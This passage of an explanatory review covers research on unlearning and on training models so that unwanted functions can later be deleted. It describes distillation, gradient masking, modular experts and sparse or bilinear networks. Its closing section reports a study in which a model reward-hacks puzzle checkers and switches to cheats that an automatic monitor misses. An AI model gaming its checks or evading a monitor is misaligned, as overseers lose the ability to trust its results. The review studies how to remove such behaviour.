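| Method | Passes through the data | Forgotten pictures, unlearned (%) | Forgotten pictures, recovered (%) | New pictures, recovered (%) |
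|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Noise worked after a single pass, but the model became worse at classifying new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in general, the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in language models with a different penalty. A weak penalty left the model vulnerable to relearning, and a strong one reduced its performance on material it was supposed to keep. Pushing the weights away was also far more damaging than RMU in the Wikipedia models described earlier.

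Moving the weights a long way doesn't guarantee that a function is deleted, because it also matters how they change. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights far, but the network still computes exactly what it did before and would relearn the function just as fast, though training is unlikely to produce such a reordering. The distance penalty also failed on a network about twice as large, which the researchers attribute to reusing settings chosen for the smaller one.

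### Copying a model's answers into a fresh network

A developer can also discard the old weights and train a new model through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that when the teacher had undergone unlearning, a student starting from random weights could learn its useful abilities without the hidden remnants of what had been unlearned.

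They first showed why matching outputs isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages by minimising

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. This quantity is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

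After a bilingual model was trained to imitate an English-only model, it behaved almost as if it had never seen Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean text, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

The difference comes from the loss, which only rewards matching outputs. Once the bilingual model's outputs match, the loss doesn't push it to remove whatever Korean machinery remains. The random student never had that machinery, and it doesn't need any to copy an English-only model's outputs.

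In practice, a developer has no perfectly clean teacher to copy, so Lee and colleagues made one with ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, but the quality of the teacher still mattered. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

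Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It starts the student from

*θ*(student) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* controls the amount of damage. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random number. Larger values of *α* gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the model.

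At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. That is still a lot of computing for one removal. UNDO may save more on labelling, since it required only 0.01% of the training data to be marked as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. When the team removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B, UNDO improved resistance but lowered scores on a broad test of academic knowledge by 4.88% on average. Other methods gave a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

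Distillation also copies anything that still shows in the teacher's outputs. For example, the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted passed from one model to another through written answers. Distillation might not copy a sleeper agent's response to its trigger if the training text never contained the trigger, but Lee and colleagues didn't test planted triggers.

### Strongly connected facts

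The chance that a fact survives unlearning may also depend on its links to other facts. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with facts from the Harry Potter books and about US senators. They built a network of names for each subject, linking those that appear together in the source text, and scored each prompt by

score = Σ (times the prompt mentions a name) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central name)

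A prompt that mentions one central character and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

One study compared two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to replace specific answers with generic ones. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

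| Stage | Correlation between a prompt's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled strongly connected facts more often than weakly connected ones. After WHP they still did, though the relationship was weaker. After GA+KL, strongly connected facts were the ones the models were least likely to recall. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes the same parameters repeatedly. They think WHP leaves the mechanism for recalling the fact intact but trains the model to give a different answer.

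To test for a causal effect, they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact. Raising the score increased correct recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced recall from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Lowering the score had the opposite effects. However, these rewrites changed the clues in the question, not the connections inside the model.

Other figures in the paper also conflict with the reversal. Before any rewriting, the GA+KL models correctly answered 37% of the high-scoring prompts in this test and 13% of the low-scoring ones. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, yet they increased recall in every GA+KL model. The reversal needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

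If this holds up, developers should choose a method to suit the fact. WHP would be a poor choice for well-connected facts, such as those about a famous person. On questions about senators, it lowered the largest model's recall only from 55.5% to 50.6%, while GA+KL lowered it to 29.4%. After GA+KL, testers should check especially for obscure facts, which would be the most likely to survive, and for invented answers, which became more common for well-connected facts.

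Shah and colleagues suggest that GA+KL comes closer to real erasure, but they tested recall only by prompting. In Lee and colleagues' work, a similar gradient method also suppressed unwanted abilities well, but those abilities returned quickly with further training. GA+KL may be enough for a chatbot whose weights stay private. A developer who plans to release the weights would still need to test whether further training restores what was removed. For that use, there is better evidence for distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network.

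## Can models be trained so that parts can be taken out cleanly?

Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network means training a second model. Developers can instead prepare for removal during the original training by steering an unwanted function into weights they plan to delete, keeping the relevant text out of the training data, or choosing an architecture in which functions overlap less.

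### Choosing which weights a text can change

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this with masks. In simplified form, each training step becomes

new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* × *g*

where *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight and *η* sets the size of the step. The developer chooses *m* for each combination of text and weight. If *m* is 1, the text changes the weight as usual, and if *m* is 0, it can't. The model still uses all its weights to process the text, so the mask affects only what it learns.

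In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model and restricted the training updates from the word "California" to one channel of the residual stream in the middle layers. The channel also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted the updates from those words. Raising the channel's value made the model write about California.

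They then tried to confine knowledge of virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text, but it rose more on ordinary text, by 1.94, presumably because the rest of the network had come to rely on neurons that were present throughout training. A little further training on ordinary text undid most of the damage. After that and a little retraining on two virology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

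### Selective gradient masking

A model is less likely to need this repair if it has already practised working without the part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built such practice into selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul's team later used to vary entanglement. Their main test also used a 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model and treated biology as the unwanted subject. In each transformer block, they marked one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for later deletion. How a text trained the model then depended on its label:

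| Training text | Weights used to process it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only the marked ones |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the marked ones | Only the unmarked ones |
| The remaining 90% | All | All |

The model therefore can't store anything from the labelled biology articles in the unmarked weights, and the random 10% train those weights to work without the marked ones. Most text, including unlabelled medicine or chemistry articles that contain some biology, trains the model normally. After training, the researchers set the marked weights to zero.

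Cloud and colleagues used the mask to block the error signal on its way back through chosen layers, which also altered the updates to earlier weights. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every update as usual and then use the mask to discard the ones they don't want, which does less harm to the rest of the model.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the marked weights too

The obvious weakness is that labels are never complete. If a tenth of the biology text has no label, that tenth can change weights anywhere in the network. In practice, much of what a model learns from this unlabeled text still collects in the marked weights, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

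Their explanation is that labelled texts build features in the marked weights that also help with related, unlabelled text. When the model trains on such text, those features are active and already improve its predictions. This leaves little error to drive the other weights to learn the same thing.

As with gradient ascent, the training signal on a token's logit is 1 − *p*. If the unmarked weights alone would give the right biological term a probability of 10%, the signal is 0.9. If the marked weights raise that probability to 90%, the signal falls to 0.1.

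Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted function. They removed the label from 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the marked weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. So

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

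Leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. With data filtering it is always 100%, because a model learns normally from any text that the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, across a range of 8 to 64 million parameters.

The mechanism is less certain than the effect. When Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking and measured the updates, Spanish text changed the marked weights far more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But Spanish also changed the unmarked weights almost as much as English did. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

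### What the model loses

The researchers compared the Wikipedia model with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's final loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 38% less training compute.

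| Method | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on related subjects (%) | Penalty on general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, marked weights deleted | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Filtering out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The filtered models do better on general knowledge than an ordinary model because they received the same amount of training, all of it on the remaining text. But masking has a small penalty, which the paper gives as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

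Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the better trade-off, because it leaves the model worse at biology for the same loss on the retained subjects. Choosing between the finished models is harder. An ordinary model matches one in biology after 1% of its training and the other after 5%, but the first also loses much more in medicine and chemistry. A developer has to decide whether the weaker biology is worth that loss.

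The filtered model also shows how never training on biology articles affects related subjects, a comparison that Wybitul and colleagues didn't report. The penalty is only 7%, so the missing articles explain little of masking's 38% penalty. The other 31 points aren't all avoidable damage, however, because absorption probably also removed biology that the model had learned from medical articles, while the filtered model kept that knowledge.

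Masking did well in a relearning attack, in which the researchers trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched an ordinary model's. This took 50 steps for the model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations. It took 325 steps for the model trained without biology articles, and 350 for both the masked model and the one with stricter filtering. The masked model started with slightly worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning. It relearned faster at first than a filtered model whose training was stopped early enough to give it the same general loss, and then about equally fast. So some of the biology may have been easy to recover, but most of it seems to have been removed.

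The models were small, and the researchers measured their loss rather than what they could do. Biology also made up about 4% of the training text, probably a larger share than most dangerous subjects would.

### Leaving the text out

Data filtering is the simplest way to prevent a function from forming. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied it to open-weight models. Teaching these models the filtered knowledge through further training was harder than restoring knowledge removed by unlearning, because their weights had never stored what was filtered out.

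Deciding which training data to remove is difficult. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It removed over 8% of the training data. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

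In the English and Spanish experiment, when the labels caught every Spanish story, filtering removed Spanish about as well as masking did and did less harm to English. Masking removed Spanish better when some labels were missing.

Filtering also produces only one version of a model per training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted several, so that a virologist could use a model with knowledge of virology and the public could use one without it. Masking can provide two versions, the model before deletion and the model after it, but Shilov and colleagues' main model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

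Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward block. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but only sometimes trains the shared weights. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and about half of the restricted text trained the shared weights. Switching off a module gave nearly the same result as training a separate model without that subject, and the resulting model resisted brief retraining about as well. GRAM needed a fifth as much training as producing five versions separately.

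When only half the data was labeled, GRAM removed more knowledge of the restricted subjects than filtering did. With its modules taken out, the GRAM model was as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. That is still a lot of remaining ability, partly because general text teaches a model much of the language that specialists use.

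Both filtering and GRAM suppressed the restricted subjects more strongly in larger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models get more of their skill in a subject from specialist text, which general text can't replace.

### Experts that can be left out

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward blocks are already divided into separate pieces, called experts. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), developers train these experts separately and can leave some out of the finished model. If only one expert was trained on a dataset, leaving out that expert should remove most of what the model learned from the data.

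DEMix, an older design, assigns one expert to each subject and runs only that expert on the subject's text. Roland and colleagues found that it did poorly when some subjects had little data, because each expert had to learn basic language separately. GRAM avoids this problem by keeping a large shared block always active.

DEMix also depends on complete labels. Cloud and colleagues tested it on 28-million-parameter models, treating stories about forests as the unwanted text. Removing the forest expert worked only when every forest story was labelled. Unlabelled stories went to the other expert, which learned about forests from them. The forest expert wasn't running on those stories, so it couldn't absorb anything from them. This fits the explanation of absorption, in which the marked part has to be active on unlabelled text to reduce the error that the rest would learn from.

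These designs all require developers to decide what should be removable before the model learns it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge that a trained mixture-of-experts model already has into new, removable experts. Masking alone was not enough, because it keeps new text on the subject out of the original experts but does not remove the knowledge already in them. The method therefore adds training that makes the original experts forget the subject and sends text about it to the new ones. More of the knowledge remained when either addition was omitted.

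### Networks with fewer connections

An architecture can also make functions easier to separate without anyone specifying which functions matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) tried this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron then has few connections, so a computation can't spread as widely.

Researchers took sparse and ordinary models with similar losses and compared them on a set of simple tasks, pruning each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers instead deleted only the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task fell severely. So the model needed these few parts, and the rest of the network couldn't simply take over.

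A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But it points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Deleting a small circuit could therefore still damage other functions.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. The follow-up describes these models as retaining only some capability at language modelling, so they are more useful for research than as replacements for ordinary models. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. This may let researchers use a sparse model to study an ordinary one.

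### Layers that multiply

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, changed the arithmetic inside each neuron instead. In place of a function such as ReLU, a bilinear neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

output = (*w* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*)

If *w* reads only one group of inputs and *v* only another, the neuron responds to that pair of groups and ignores everything else.

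The researchers trained small networks on the sum of two functions of three groups of inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃:

*y* = *x*₁ᵀ*A* *x*₂ + *x*₂ᵀ*B* *x*₃

The matrices *A* and *B* are fixed. Both functions use *x*₂, so a network could easily learn neurons that serve both. In the bilinear network, each active neuron contributed to only one function. The researchers deleted neurons in order of their contribution to the first function, and could remove almost all of that function while keeping over 90% of the network's accuracy on the second. In the ReLU network, most neurons responded to all three groups, and deleting neurons degraded both functions together.

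Nema and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the separation. Suppose the target consists of several perpendicular components. If *c* is the strength with which the network has learned one component and *s* is its target strength, then under idealised training

rate of change of *c* = −*k* (*c* − *s*)

where *k* is positive and depends only on that component. No other component appears in the equation, so retraining with *s* = 0 removes this one and leaves the rest alone. The proof assumes a squared error, very small starting weights and infinitely small training steps.

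It also assumes that the functions are perpendicular to begin with. Arithmetic and reciting memorised text may not be, and no experiment in the paper involves a language model. With more complicated versions of the two functions, the advantage over ReLU persisted but the separation became less clean. Many language models, including Llama, already have feed-forward blocks that multiply two sums in nearly this way. Removing functions from them is still messy, so multiplication doesn't guarantee clean removal, though it may help.

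### Functions that nobody named

The main limit of masking, filtering and removable experts is that developers have to know before training what they will want to remove, and unintended functions often surprise them. For example, OpenAI had no reason to set aside weights for goblin-related behavior before training.

Developers can sometimes name a broad type of behaviour without foreseeing every form of it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case using reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They gave Qwen3-8B number puzzles and had it return both a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by making the checker accept anything, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor recognised only the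 first of these methods.

When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped writing fake checkers and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. Their method, GRAFT, does not change the reward. It adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to the model. Answers that the monitor flags train only the first adapter, and all other answers train both. By the end of training, the model wrote fake checkers in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the first adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Without the routing of flagged answers to one adapter, deleting an adapter left a cheating rate of about 22%.

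This result is weak evidence about cheating that the monitor misses, because the undetected kinds never became common during training. The model was already earning its reward with fake checkers and had little to gain from other tricks. Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model provide better evidence. One of them gave extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor couldn't detect "indeed". In some of these tasks, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deleting the adapter still suppressed them. However, the method can fail if what the adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind.

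The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of that cheating was labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on data with all the cheating filtered out cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced too little cheating for the test to distinguish them. They did only one training run per method.

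The methods that steer learning need different amounts of advance knowledge, and researchers have tested them at very different sizes:

| Method | What developers need in advance | Parameters in the language models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Some words or texts related to the function | 28 million to 0.7 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | Labels for much of the unwanted text | 8 to 254 million |
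| GRAM | Labels for at least some text on each subject | 26 million to 5 billion |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some of the behaviour | 135 million to 8 billion in reinforcement learning, 32 billion in fine-tuning |

Even the largest of these is much smaller than leading commercial models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would erode the separation.

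Sparse and bilinear networks could make even an unexpected function easier to remove, because nobody has to name the function in advance. An auditor still has to notice it before removing it. The evidence for bilinear layers comes from toy problems, and sparse models are not capable enough to replace ordinary ones.

Developers could also separate what a model learns by the source of the training instead of by the function they fear. If OpenAI had confined everything the model learned from the "Nerdy" reward to a separate adapter, deleting that adapter might have removed the goblins even though nobody had predicted them. None of these studies tests this idea on an unforeseen behaviour, and deleting the adapter would also have removed anything useful the model learned from the same reward.
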